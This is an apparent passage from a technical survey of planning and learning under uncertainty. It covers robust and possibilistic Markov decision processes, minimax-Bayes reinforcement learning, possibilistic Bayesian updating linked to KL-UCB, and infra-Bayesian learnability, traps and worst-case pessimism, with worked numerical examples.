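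An agent that uses its knowledge of links must therefore generally give up exact planning. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) instead use search methods that improve a policy step by step. They note that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often non-rectangular, so the problem extends beyond unusual cases such as machines that share a power supply.

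### Building the sets from data

The simplest sets give an interval for each transition probability, which makes the worst distribution easy to find. Each next state first gets its lower limit, and the remaining probability then goes to the least valuable states first, up to their upper limits. For example, three next states might be worth 0, 0.5 and 1, with intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. The lower limits use up 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, 0.2 raises the worst state to its upper limit of 0.3, and the other 0.2 raises the middle state to 0.4. The expected value is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5.

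Another kind of set contains every distribution within a certain "distance" of the observed frequencies. Let q(s′) be the fraction of past trials of action a in state s that led to s′. The *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)),

which is 0 if p equals q and positive otherwise. The set contains every p with D(p‖q) ≤ t. For n trials and a desired level of confidence, statistical theory gives the limit t, which is proportional to 1/n. (It is the corresponding quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by 2n, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are states.) The confidence level is approximate and improves with more data.

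In the go-or-stop problem, suppose 75 of 100 past attempts reached the goal. At 95% confidence, t is 0.0192 and the lowest p in the set is about 0.662, which is below the break-even point of 0.683, so the agent stops. After 150 successes in 200 attempts, the lowest p is about 0.689, so the agent goes. The estimate is 0.75 in both cases, but the additional data narrow the set enough to change the decision.

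With many states, searching through all the distributions in such a set would be slow. Iyengar shows that the lowest expected value of a function v equals

max over β > 0 of −βt − β log Σ q(s′)e^(−v(s′)/β),

so the agent only has to search over the single number β.

Every distribution in these sets gives probability 0 to any next state that never appeared in the data, because q gives it 0 and D(p‖q) is infinite for any p that gives it more. The agent then plans as if that transition were impossible, which could be disastrous if it is merely rare. A set based on the sum of the absolute differences |p(s′) − q(s′)| avoids this problem because its worst case moves a fixed amount of probability from the best states to the worst one, even if the worst one never appeared in the data.

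An agent that builds 1,000 separate sets at 95% confidence should expect about 50 of them to miss the true distribution. Wiesemann and colleagues instead build a single region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, so the policy achieves its worst-case return or better with at least that confidence. Separate sets also allow every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once, which a joint region can exclude.

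Iyengar tested sets based on relative entropy on random problems in which the agent decides when to stop. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's return was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high. Both figures depend on the estimate and the sets around it, so they don't measure how the two policies would have done in the process that generated the data.

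### Training in a simulator

*Sample complexity* is the amount of data a learner needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. It depends on where the data come from. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, report that most work on reinforcement learning in robust MDPs assumes that each set is a ball, containing every distribution within a given distance of a central one, and that the training data come from the process at the centre of the balls.

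The usual motivation is a robot that trains in a simulator and then has to work in the physical world. The simulator's transition probabilities are the centres of the balls, and the radius allows for the simulator's errors. More data from the simulator improve the estimate of the centres but don't shrink the radius, as they would for a confidence region, because the designer has chosen it. If the simulator has p = 0.75 and the designer allows an error of 0.15 either way, the agent in the go-or-stop problem will choose to stop however long it trains.

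The guarantee holds only if the physical world's transition probabilities lie inside the balls, and simulator data can't confirm this. Appel and Kosoy object that the approach needs an accurate simulator and a learner whose hypotheses include that simulator. They study agents that learn by acting directly in the robust process, which requires a different measure of success.

### Merging states

Sets of transition probabilities can also arise when nothing about the process is uncertain. Suppose an engine is cool, hot or broken, and each round in which it starts out working earns 1. The exact probabilities are:

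| | Cool next | Hot next | Broken next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool now | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hot now | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A broken engine stays broken. An agent that can't measure the engine's temperature, or doesn't track it, can merge "cool" and "hot" into a single state, "working". The probability that a working engine breaks is then between 0.1 and 0.4.

In infra-Bayesianism, a robust MDP with a credal set for each state and action is called a *crisp supra-MDP*. "Crisp" means that the sets contain ordinary probability distributions instead of a-measures, and "supra" means that the agent minimizes the highest expected loss. When the states of a detailed process are merged into groups, each group's credal set is the smallest closed convex set containing the transition distributions of its states, with the probabilities of next states in the same group added together.

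If the rewards depend only on the merged state and the action, a policy guarantees at least as much in the detailed process as in the merged one, because the set contains the true transition distribution of every detailed state. The engine's chance of breaking depends on its temperature, and so on its history, but the guarantee still holds because the distribution can be any member of the set in each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case value for the merged engine is V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.6V, or about 2.17. The detailed process has a higher value whether the engine starts cool (3.70) or hot (2.60).

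The merged description would be useful if the full process had too many states to plan with, or had parts that nobody could describe exactly. But an agent that uses it can't act on the distinctions lost in merging. If resting cooled the engine, the best policy might be to rest only when the engine is hot, and the merged process has no separate state for a hot engine. Merging the two states of the recovering lever likewise produces the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 that hid the gain from alternating.

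### A worst-case prior

The worst case can also be taken over priors instead of transition distributions. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which nature picks a prior over whole processes and the agent picks a policy without seeing the prior. Chance then draws a process from the prior, and that process stays fixed. Because nature can't change the transition probabilities partway through, as a robust MDP's adversary can, the agent can use what it observes in one round to learn about the next.

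If nature minimises the agent's return, the result can be absurd, because nature may pick a process that never gives any reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore have nature maximise the agent's Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall from the return that an agent who knew the process would get.

Suppose the chance p in the go-or-stop problem is either 0.6 or 0.9. These are the regrets of four policies:

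| Policy | Regret if p = 0.6 | Regret if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0.0301 |
| Go once, stop if that fails | 0.0104 | 0.0027 |
| Keep going | 0.0163 | 0 |
| Go once with probability 0.797, otherwise stop at once | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |

The last policy has the smallest worst-case regret. The least favorable prior gives p = 0.9 a probability of about 0.275, which makes stopping at once and trying once equally good for a Bayesian. The robust agent always stops. The minimax-Bayes agent usually tries once, because it would lose more by passing up a good process than by trying a bad one. It gives up after a failure because failures are four times as likely when p is 0.6 as when p is 0.9.

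Knowing the worst-case prior isn't enough to find this policy, because stopping at once is also optimal under that prior but has a regret of 0.0301 if p is 0.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that, in general, a best response to the worst-case prior needn't be a minimax policy, and the agent may have to mix several best responses. For finitely many processes and rounds, they prove that the game has a value, so the lowest regret the agent can guarantee equals the highest that nature can force.

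In their experiments, the worst prior for a two-armed bandit with a discount factor of 0.9 treated both arms alike and put slightly more weight on extreme chances of payment than an even prior does. With sets of 16 random processes, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for an even prior. For an infinite set of processes with five states and two actions, they could only approximate the solution and had no guarantee of robustness, but the approximate minimax policy was still the most robust of the three policies they compared across six priors.

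## Planning and learning with possibility measures

An agent that describes its environment by degrees of possibility can also plan backwards one step at a time. If the degrees only rank outcomes, the agent can't discount or add up rewards as in the robust Bellman equation, so it plans using minima and maxima.

### Possibilistic Markov decision processes

A *possibilistic Markov decision process* has a possibility distribution π(s′|s, a) over the next state s′ for each state s and action a. Each state also has a utility μ(s), on the same scale as the degrees of possibility. In a 1999 conference paper, now online as Sabbadin (2013), Régis Sabbadin gave a planning method for such processes, with or without a fixed end.

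A *trajectory* is a sequence of states that a policy may produce. Its possibility is the lowest possibility of any of its transitions, and its utility is the lowest utility of any of its states. The pessimistic and optimistic criteria then apply to trajectories exactly as they applied to single states. The agent doesn't have to list the trajectories, because the best pessimistic score satisfies

u(s) = max over a of min{μ(s), min over s′ of max(1 − π(s′|s, a), u(s′))},

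and the best optimistic score satisfies

u(s) = max over a of min{μ(s), max over s′ of min(π(s′|s, a), u(s′))}.

On the right, u(s′) is the score with one step fewer to go. At the last step, u(s) = μ(s).

Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Policies for Stationary Possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of someone who runs a startup and is rich but unknown, a state with utility 0.5. Advertising is certain to make this person rich and famous (0.7). Saving money leaves things as they are with possibility 1, but with possibility 0.2 the person ends up poor and unknown (0.3), and stays that way. A famous person can only save, after which staying famous and being forgotten both have possibility 1. Over two steps, the policies "save" and "advertise" have these trajectories:

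| Policy | Trajectory | π | μ | max(1 − π, μ) | min(π, μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | unknown, poor, poor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Save | unknown, unknown, poor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Save | unknown, unknown, unknown | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advertise | unknown, famous, famous | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advertise | unknown, famous, unknown | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy's pessimistic score is the lowest number in its fifth column, and its optimistic score is the highest number in its sixth. Each policy has a pessimistic score of 0.5 and an optimistic score of 0.5.

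The slides for the paper also give the recursions without μ(s), so that only the final state counts. The pessimist's best plan is then to save first and advertise last, which scores 0.7. Advertising immediately scores only 0.5, because the fame may be gone by the end. Saving once could lead to poverty, but the possibility of this is only 0.2, so it doesn't lower the score.

If the process has no fixed end, the agent can repeat the update until the scores stop changing. In an ordinary Markov decision process, discounting makes the repeated updates converge. Sabbadin instead assumes that the agent can always choose to stay where it is, and that only the final state matters. The scores then never fall between rounds, and they can take only finitely many values, so they eventually stop changing.

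Drougard, Farges and colleagues (2013), in *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs*, found that this method computes the right scores but may return the wrong policy. Suppose one move takes the agent to a goal worth 1. After the first round of computation, the agent's present state is worth 1 too. In the next round, staying put scores as well as moving because it also leads to a state worth 1, so the agent may stay forever. To prevent this, they record a new action only when it raises the state's score. They prove that this gives an optimal policy for the optimistic criterion, but they expect a proof for the pessimistic one to be hard.

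### When the agent can't see the state

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only signs of the current state. The usual method treats the agent's belief about the state as a state in its own right and plans over beliefs. If the beliefs are probability distributions, there are infinitely many of them even for two states. Possibilistic beliefs on a finite scale are finite in number. With n states and k degrees, Drougard and colleagues count

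kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ

of them, since at least one state must have the top degree. For three states of a spring and the degrees 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, that makes 4³ − 3³ = 37.

Sabbadin updates a belief by giving each state the smaller of its current degree and the observation's degree in that state. The rule then raises every state with the largest result to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the spring has degrees 1 for new, 0.6 for worn and 0.2 for broken, and a failed pull has possibility 0.2 with a new spring and 1 with the others. After one failure, the smaller degrees are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the new belief is (0.2, 1, 0.2), and "worn" is now the most plausible state. Every later failure gives the same belief, so the rule cannot add up evidence, even though a thousand failures in a row would strongly suggest that the spring is broken.

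Sabbadin's example is a robot that must reach one corner of a small room. It doesn't know where it starts and can sense only the walls around its square. Only eight beliefs can arise, and the scores stop changing after four rounds of updates. The resulting policy has a pessimistic score of 0.8 when the robot starts with no information about its position.

Larger problems soon become unmanageable because the number of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. Drougard and colleagues reduce this number by splitting the state into a part the agent sees and a hidden part, so that the agent needs a belief only about the hidden part. In their test problem, a robot on a grid knows its own position but not which of two targets it should reach. A 3 × 3 grid gives 18 states, and with five degrees of possibility there are more than 3.7 trillion beliefs. After the split, there are nine positions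 with nine possible beliefs each, or 81 combinations.

They then compared this robot with a probabilistic one in 10,000 simulated runs on a 10 × 10 grid. Both robots took pictures of the targets while moving. In the probabilistic robot's model, pictures became less accurate with distance but were still right at least 64% of the time from the farthest corner. In the simulation, however, pictures taken from more than four squares away were wrong more often than right. The possibilistic robot performed better under these conditions, and also when both robots started with a strong belief in the wrong target.

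The reason is the same feature that stops the agent from learning about the spring. Once the possibilistic robot had seen a target from close up, less reliable pictures from farther away couldn't change its belief. The probabilistic robot updated its belief with every picture. It set off towards the wrong target, corrected itself when it got close, and then switched back while crossing the middle of the grid.

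This is a fair demonstration that a correct ranking ("closer pictures are more reliable") can work better than wrong error rates. But a probabilistic robot with the right error rates would also have avoided the problem, because it would have treated a distant picture of one target as evidence for the other.

### Comparing whole policies

In the startup example, saving and advertising tie, even though only saving can end in poverty within two steps. This is the drowning effect again, and it gets worse over time. A trajectory is only as good as its worst state, and the person starts in a state worth 0.5, so no policy can score more than 0.5, however good the later states are.

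Ben Amor and colleagues extend the lexicographic refinement to whole policies. In the optimistic version, each trajectory becomes a list of all its utilities and degrees of possibility, sorted from lowest to highest. The agent then compares the best trajectory of one policy with the best of the other, and goes on to the second-best only if these are equal. For the startup, the best trajectories are

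advertise: (0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1)

save: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1)

The first numbers are the old optimistic scores. The second numbers differ, so advertising wins.

The version for cautious agents instead sorts each list from highest to lowest. As defined, it can reverse the pessimistic ranking it is meant to refine. For example, a path that is certain to pass through states worth 0.9 and 0.1 has a pessimistic score of 0.1, while a path that is certain to pass through two states worth 0.5 has a score of 0.5. The refinement ranks the first path higher because it compares 0.9 with 0.5 first. The experiments use only the optimistic version, which doesn't have this problem.

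*Lexicographic value iteration* stores a table of sorted trajectories for each state instead of a single score. In each round, it builds a table for each action from the tables of the possible next states, sorts it, and keeps the table of the best action. The tables grow quickly, reaching 2²⁵ (about 34 million) trajectories after 25 steps if each action has two possible next states.

The practical version keeps only the first l rows and c columns of each table. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that trimming the tables in every round gives the same result as trimming the full table at the end. With l = c = 1, only the old optimistic score remains. Trimming also makes the method converge when the process never ends.

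They tested it on 100 random processes for each setting, each with 25 states, four actions per state and two possible next states per action. With 40 × 40 tables and a horizon of 25 steps, planning took less than a second on an ordinary computer. With 200 × 200 tables, the trimmed method found the same optimal solution as the full one in about 90% of cases. The quality dropped with longer horizons, but at least 70% of the actions were still optimal at 25 steps.

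*Policy iteration* evaluates a complete policy and then improves it. With 10 × 10 tables, it needed 9.7 rounds on average, against 20.2 for value iteration, but this saved little time (0.091 seconds against 0.1).

These experiments show that one can compute lexicographic policies for small problems. They measure success by agreement with the full lexicographic ranking, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent that follows this ranking is better off.

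### Learning the degrees from experience

So far the agent has known the degrees of possibility in advance. *Towards possibilistic reinforcement learning algorithms* (Sabbadin, 2001) proposed learning them. The rewards may be qualitative, or may combine over time by a minimum instead of a sum. The agent uses dynamic programming to solve a possibilistic model of the process while it is still learning that model. According to Ben Amor and colleagues, the model comes from simulated trajectories with randomly chosen actions.

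An agent can estimate a transition's probability from such data by counting how often the transition occurs, but Ben Amor and colleagues point out that nothing similar works directly for possibility degrees. The agent could convert the frequencies with the transformation described earlier for probabilities, so that next states that occur 6, 3 and 1 times in ten trials get degrees of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. However, an agent with reliable frequencies has less reason to use possibility theory, and when it has few trials, these degrees don't show how unreliable the frequencies are.

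The proposal seems to have had few direct successors by 2026. In 2018, Ben Amor and colleagues still listed reinforcement learning of lexicographic policies as future work. *Distributed Possibilistic Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) is closely related. In it, a population of agents tries to find the best of n options by using feedback and combining their possibility distributions when they meet, but the agents don't plan sequences of actions.

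### A Bayes' rule with a maximum

If the degrees are real quantities, the agent can multiply them, and evidence adds up. Let f(θ) be the prior possibility of a parameter value θ, and let p(x|θ) be the probability of the data x if θ is true. Thomas and Houssineau give the posterior as

f(θ|x) = p(x|θ)f(θ) / max over θ′ of p(x|θ′)f(θ′).

*Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) uses a form of Bayes' rule that differs from the usual one mainly in that the prior is a possibility function and the denominator is a maximum instead of an integral.

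With this rule, the agent does learn about the spring. The chance of a failure is 0.2 with a new spring, 0.5 with a worn one and 1 with a broken one. After two failures, the products are 1 × 0.04, 0.6 × 0.25 and 0.2 × 1. Dividing by the largest gives (0.2, 0.75, 1), so "broken" is already the most plausible state.

Total ignorance is no obstacle either. Suppose a lever pays on 3 of 4 pulls, and the prior gives every chance of payment θ degree 1. The likelihood θ³(1 − θ) is highest at θ = 0.75, where it is 0.105. At θ = 0.5 it is 0.0625, so

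f(0.5|x) = 0.0625/0.105 ≈ 0.59.

By contrast, updating each prior in the set of all priors over θ never narrows the set. The possibilistic rule avoids this problem because it compares how well different values of θ predicted the data. Keeping every θ whose posterior degree of possibility is at least one half is the compromise described earlier between inertia and a jump to certainty.

The multiplication requires the strength of the evidence to be meaningful. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that any power of a possibility function is also a possibility function. Squaring the posterior, for example, lowers the degree of θ = 0.5 from 0.59 to 0.35, as if the agent had seen the same results twice. The power is fixed at 1 when the likelihood is a probability of the data, but someone has to choose it when the evidence is itself a possibility function, such as an expert's grades.

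### The link to bandit algorithms

The posterior with a flat prior also leads to a standard way to explore. The argument below is derived from the definitions and has not been tested on possibilistic agents.

Suppose a lever pays on k of n pulls, and write q = k/n for the observed rate. The likelihood θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is highest at θ = q, so

−ln f(θ) = k ln(q/θ) + (n − k) ln((1 − q)/(1 − θ)).

Since k = nq and n − k = n(1 − q), this is

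−ln f(θ) = n[q ln(q/θ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − θ))] = n·D(q‖θ),

where D(q‖θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed rate from θ. For 3 payments in 4 pulls, D(0.75‖0.5) is 0.131, and e^(−4 × 0.131) is 0.59, as before. The values of θ with degree at least α are therefore exactly those with

n·D(q‖θ) ≤ ln(1/α).

KL-UCB, a variant of the UCB algorithm, computes the largest θ in this set for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest value. The limit on the right grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of rounds t, which corresponds to a cut at a level α of about 1/t.

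At a fixed possibility level of 0.1, the interval for a lever's payout probability is 0.24 to 0.99 if it paid on 3 of 4 pulls, and 0.70 to 0.79 if it paid on 300 of 400. An agent that compares upper ends pulls the first lever and learns more about it, while a maximin agent compares lower ends and pulls the second. Both agents use the same possibilistic posterior, so the guarantees for KL-UCB depend on the optimistic choice and don't follow from the posterior alone.

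The divergence here takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one Iyengar used to build sets for planning. Unlike Iyengar's sets, these sets allow outcomes that never occurred in the data. For example, after 4 payments in 4 pulls, f(θ) is θ⁴, so θ = 0.9 has degree 0.66, and a failure remains quite possible.

A cut at level α isn't necessarily a confidence region with error rate α. In large samples, a 95% region corresponds to a cut at about 0.15. Cutting at 0.05 gives a 95% region if the agent first replaces f(θ) with the calibrated degrees described earlier. *Asymptotic efficiency of inferential models and a possibilistic Bernstein--von Mises theorem* (2024) also uses these degrees.

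### Limit theorems and tests

Hieu and colleagues prove three results about what happens as data accumulate. The first is a version of the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, which in ordinary statistics says that under mild conditions a Bayesian's posterior approaches a bell curve. The possibilistic bell curve has height 1 at its centre. For the lever it is

exp(−n(θ − q)²/(2q(1 − q))).

With 3 payments in 4 pulls, the curve gives θ = 0.5 a degree of 0.51, while the exact posterior gives 0.59. With 300 payments in 400 pulls, the two are closer, and at θ = 0.72 the curve gives 0.38 and the posterior 0.40.

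The other two are versions of the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem. *Elements of asymptotic theory with outer probability measures* (2019) had already derived such laws, which lead to a notion of expected value as the most plausible value instead of an average. This value alone is a poor guide to action. The most plausible chance of payment is 0.75 both after 4 pulls and after 400, so an agent that uses only this value has no reason to explore the lever it knows less about.

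The theorems support the rule as a method of inference, since they show that it behaves much like Bayesian inference when there is plenty of data. They don't cover how an agent should collect the data or how much reward it will receive.

The tests so far also concern prediction. Thomas and Houssineau applied the posterior to *active learning*, in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled. They built a possibilistic version of the Gaussian process, a standard model for unknown functions, and tried two rules for choosing examples on simulated and real classification problems. In each case, at least one of the rules did better than the baselines. However, the comparison left out methods that estimate how much a new label would improve the model as a whole, and trying two rules made it more likely that at least one would beat the baselines.

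Ni and colleagues apply the approach to deep learning to represent how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) develops approximations for posteriors that are too complicated to calculate exactly.

Active learning comes closest to the situation of an acting agent, because the program chooses which examples to have labeled. But a bad choice wastes only one label. The program never has to give up reward to learn, and its choices can't leave it in a state where it does worse later.

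## Learning when each hypothesis is a set of distributions

A credal set can describe one regularity of an environment and leave the rest unspecified. Infra-Bayesianism bases its theory of learning on such partial hypotheses. The agent tries to learn which regularities it can rely on.

### A rule for half of the bits

On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits are all 0, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 1. This set is closed and convex, and it can be described in one line even if no computer could generate the odd-numbered bits.

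Suppose that before each bit the agent may guess its value or pass. A right guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing earns 0. An agent that knows the rule guesses 0 on the even bits and passes on the odd ones, so it earns an average of 1/2 per round whatever the odd bits are.

A Bayesian who averages over the members of the set gets a single distribution, and so makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as dogmatic because they can work only with hypotheses of limited computational complexity, and so are certain from the start that the world's complexity is limited too.

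A Bayesian can still learn the rule in some cases. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor with a prior over all computable hypotheses. If every even bit has the same value, the probability the predictor gives that value on even bits approaches 1, even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. It is an open question whether the predictor also learns the right probabilities when the even bits are independent tosses of a biased coin. So the example is better evidence that Bayesian guarantees are hard to prove here than that Bayesian prediction fails.

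At most one Bayesian hypothesis can be right, because each describes the world completely, but hypotheses that describe only part of the world can be true together. For example, "every even bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0" both hold in Kosoy's world. The agent can also combine hypotheses by intersecting their sets. If the even bits are 0 and each odd bit equals the bit after it, only the sequence of all zeros remains.

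### Laws and priors over laws

What the agent sees usually depends on what it does, so a hypothesis has to give a credal set for each policy. Let E be a set of environments. A policy π and an environment μ in E together determine a probability distribution μ^π over infinite histories. A *crisp causal law*, the term in the introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, is the map

Λ(π) = the smallest closed convex set that contains μ^π for every μ in E.

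It does for whole policies what Kosoy's map H did for single actions.

The value of a policy under a law is the lowest expected return the law allows:

V(π, Λ) = min over p in Λ(π) of (1 − γ)E_p[G].

The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted return G into an average reward per round. The agent then puts an ordinary prior w over laws and chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ w(Λ)·V(π, Λ).

The sum above takes the worst case within each law and averages across laws. Kosoy points out that one can also merge all the laws into one. Each way of choosing one distribution from every law's set gives an average, weighted by the prior. These averages form a new credal set, and the lowest expected return over that set equals the sum.

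*Infradistributions* are more general than credal sets. Like lower expectations, they never assign a lower value to a higher payoff, and the value of a mixture of payoffs is at least the same mixture of their values. But doubling the stakes need not double the value. Their main purpose is to support the update rule that keeps an agent to its plan, but they can also express a guarantee that varies with the true distribution. Suppose a ticket wins 1 on red and loses 1 on black. One a-measure makes red certain and has offset 0, and another makes black certain and has offset 2. Holding s tickets is worth s under the first and 2 − s under the second, so the worst-case value is highest at s = 1. An agent with a credal set would have no such reason to stop at one ticket, since it does best by buying either none or as many as it can. The offset plays the same role here as the term c(p) in the variational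 model.

### What counts as learning

The regret of a policy under a law is the gap between its value and the highest value any policy has under that law. A class of laws is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret under every law in the class approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. A patient agent then gets nearly as much as it could have guaranteed if it had known the law.

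Any class of bandit laws, in which each action has its own fixed credal set, is learnable. *Performance guarantees* sketches why. The agent mostly takes the action with the best average reward so far, and tries the others less and less often without ever stopping. Suppose action a guarantees an average reward of at least v. An adversary that knows the policy can lure the agent away from a by giving high rewards for a worse action for a while. But the agent stays with that action only while its average is higher than a's, and a's average can't stay below v in the long run. So the adversary has to give the agent as much reward during the lure as it later takes back.

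Laws with finitely many states are also learnable if the agent can reach any state from any other with certainty, whatever the adversary does within the law. If a countable class is learnable, the agent can learn it by following the best policy for any prior that gives every law nonzero weight.

### Traps

Some classes of hypotheses aren't learnable because some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't go back. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the other to a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. However it chooses, its regret is at least 1/2 in one of the two cases, no matter how patient it is.

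An action with irreversible consequences of this kind is a *trap*. Replacing environments with laws doesn't help, because every environment is also a law. The agent can still choose the best policy for its prior, but nothing guarantees that this policy does well in the world it is in. *Performance guarantees* observes that the real world is full of traps, such as death, and that neither the classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of how to deal with them.

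### Is the agent too timid?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism ask why an agent should plan for the worst case. People don't plan their afternoon around the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replies that the agent doesn't have to plan this way either, because its prior ranges over many laws, some of which limit the chance of a stroke. An agent that learns such a law plans accordingly. It assumes the worst only about matters that none of its laws can constrain.

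The following example also supports the reply. Suppose the agent gives 95% of its prior to a law under which anything may happen, including the end of the world, whatever the agent does. Every policy has value 0 under this law, so the law does not affect the choice, and the agent chooses using the remaining 5% of its prior.

The reply is weaker if the pessimistic law leaves one safe option. Suppose the agent considers two laws, and lever A pays half the time under both. Lever B always pays under the "reliable" law, which has prior weight w, but its payouts are unconstrained under the "open" law.

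Always pulling A is worth 0.5. The agent could instead pull B until it first fails and then switch to A for good. Under the reliable law this is worth 1. Under the open law the worst case is a failure on the first pull, so it is worth 0.5γ. Trying B is therefore better if

w + (1 − w)·0.5γ > 0.5.

For a single pull (γ = 0), the agent tries B only if w is above 0.5. This threshold falls to 0.091 with γ = 0.9 and to 0.0099 with γ = 0.99. A patient agent will try B even if it gives the reliable law little weight, because the reward it risks on one pull is small compared with what it could gain on later pulls.

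Now suppose that a failure of B breaks the machine for good. Trying B is then worth at most w, so however patient the agent is, it tries B only if w is above 0.5. If w is 0.4, it pulls A forever, because pulling A gives it no evidence about B. The same happens even without a trap if the reliable law isn't in the class. So Kosoy's reply works well when mistakes are recoverable and the class contains a law that limits the danger. Otherwise, the agent's caution depends on its prior. A Bayesian also depends on its prior when there are traps, but it could give B a moderate chance of failure, whereas this agent always treats the open law as certain failure.

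### When things go too well

An agent that has prepared for the worst may not know how to respond to good luck. *Performance guarantees* gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The rain then stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws explains such good luck in a hostile world, so it has no plan for this situation and no reason to avoid touching the stove.

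For example, suppose that touching the stove adds a loss of 1, and that each day also brings either good luck, which adds no loss, or bad luck, which adds a loss of 3. The agent can't influence its luck. Its laws are bandit laws, each of which limits the daily chance of bad luck. One possible policy is to touch the stove as long as good and bad days alternate exactly, and never again after the first exception.

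This quirk causes almost no regret under any of the laws. If the chance of bad luck is limited to something below 1, an adversary can't keep up the alternation for long. If there is no limit, the adversary does more damage by causing bad luck every day than by alternating. The agent loses 3 a day with constant bad luck, but only 2.5 a day with alternation (1.5 from the luck and 1 from the stove). The policy therefore counts as having learned the whole class. But in a world where good and bad days alternate, the agent burns its hand every day.

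A richer class of laws rules out more of these quirks. Suppose the bad days are exactly those whose number is square-free, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. No law with finitely many states describes this pattern exactly, but "every fourth day and every ninth day is good" is true and simple. Under this law, an adversary can make two thirds of all days bad, for an average loss of 2 a day. If a quirk made the agent touch the stove whenever its luck followed the square-free pattern, the adversary would prefer that pattern. About 61% of days would be bad, for an average loss of 1.82 a day, and touching the stove would add 1, for a total of 2.82. The quirk would therefore cause a regret of 0.82 a day, so an agent that has learned this law can't have it.

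This is an advantage over the classical theory, in which a class of finite-state processes doesn't exclude the square-free quirk. The approximate law helps because it is close enough to the truth to leave little good luck unexplained. Nobody knows how detailed a class of laws must be to do this in realistic environments.

The problem is hard to fix with laws such as "the stove always burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per day", because they require a choice of averaging period. If the period is a fixed number of days, ever longer runs of good and bad luck will violate the law. If it is the agent's whole life, the law must depend on the discount factor, and then learnability fails. For example, under one such law the stove burns the agent for half of its expected lifetime and then turns things to gold, and the agent can test this only by spending half its life touching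 stoves.

These quirky policies are permitted but not required, and the best policy for a sensible prior would probably avoid them. But computing that policy is usually intractable. The best policy for a contrived prior can also make the agent keep obeying messages in its observations that promise a large reward for actions that otherwise lose reward, even after many of these promises have failed. *Performance guarantees* shows that this can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents.

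### Whether this is the right guarantee

Someone who worries that the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses might hope for a guarantee relative to the truth. Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent only with what a law guarantees. Vinayak Pathak, commenting on *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, had expected credal sets to have a different role. He suggested keeping ordinary environments as hypotheses and using a credal set C of priors over them. The agent would then try to minimise

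max over ζ in C of E_{μ∼ζ}[R(π, μ)],

where R(π, μ) is the ordinary regret of policy π in environment μ. If C contains every prior, this is the worst-case regret, and if it contains only one, it is the Bayesian regret.

Kosoy answered that this doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. Every term in the formula compares the agent with the best policy for some environment on its list, so a small value doesn't show how well the agent will do in an environment that isn't on the list. A list of laws still doesn't contain the true environment, but it may contain a coarser description that is true of that environment, and the guarantee for that description then applies.

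The answer succeeds in this sense, but the guarantee is modest. A true but vague law guarantees little, as the interval for the recovering lever showed. *Performance guarantees* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though it describes the approach as a plausible step forward.

### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent needs something other than better hypotheses to deal with traps, and one option is to ask a mentor who knows how to avoid them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that combines worst-case planning with help from a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe.

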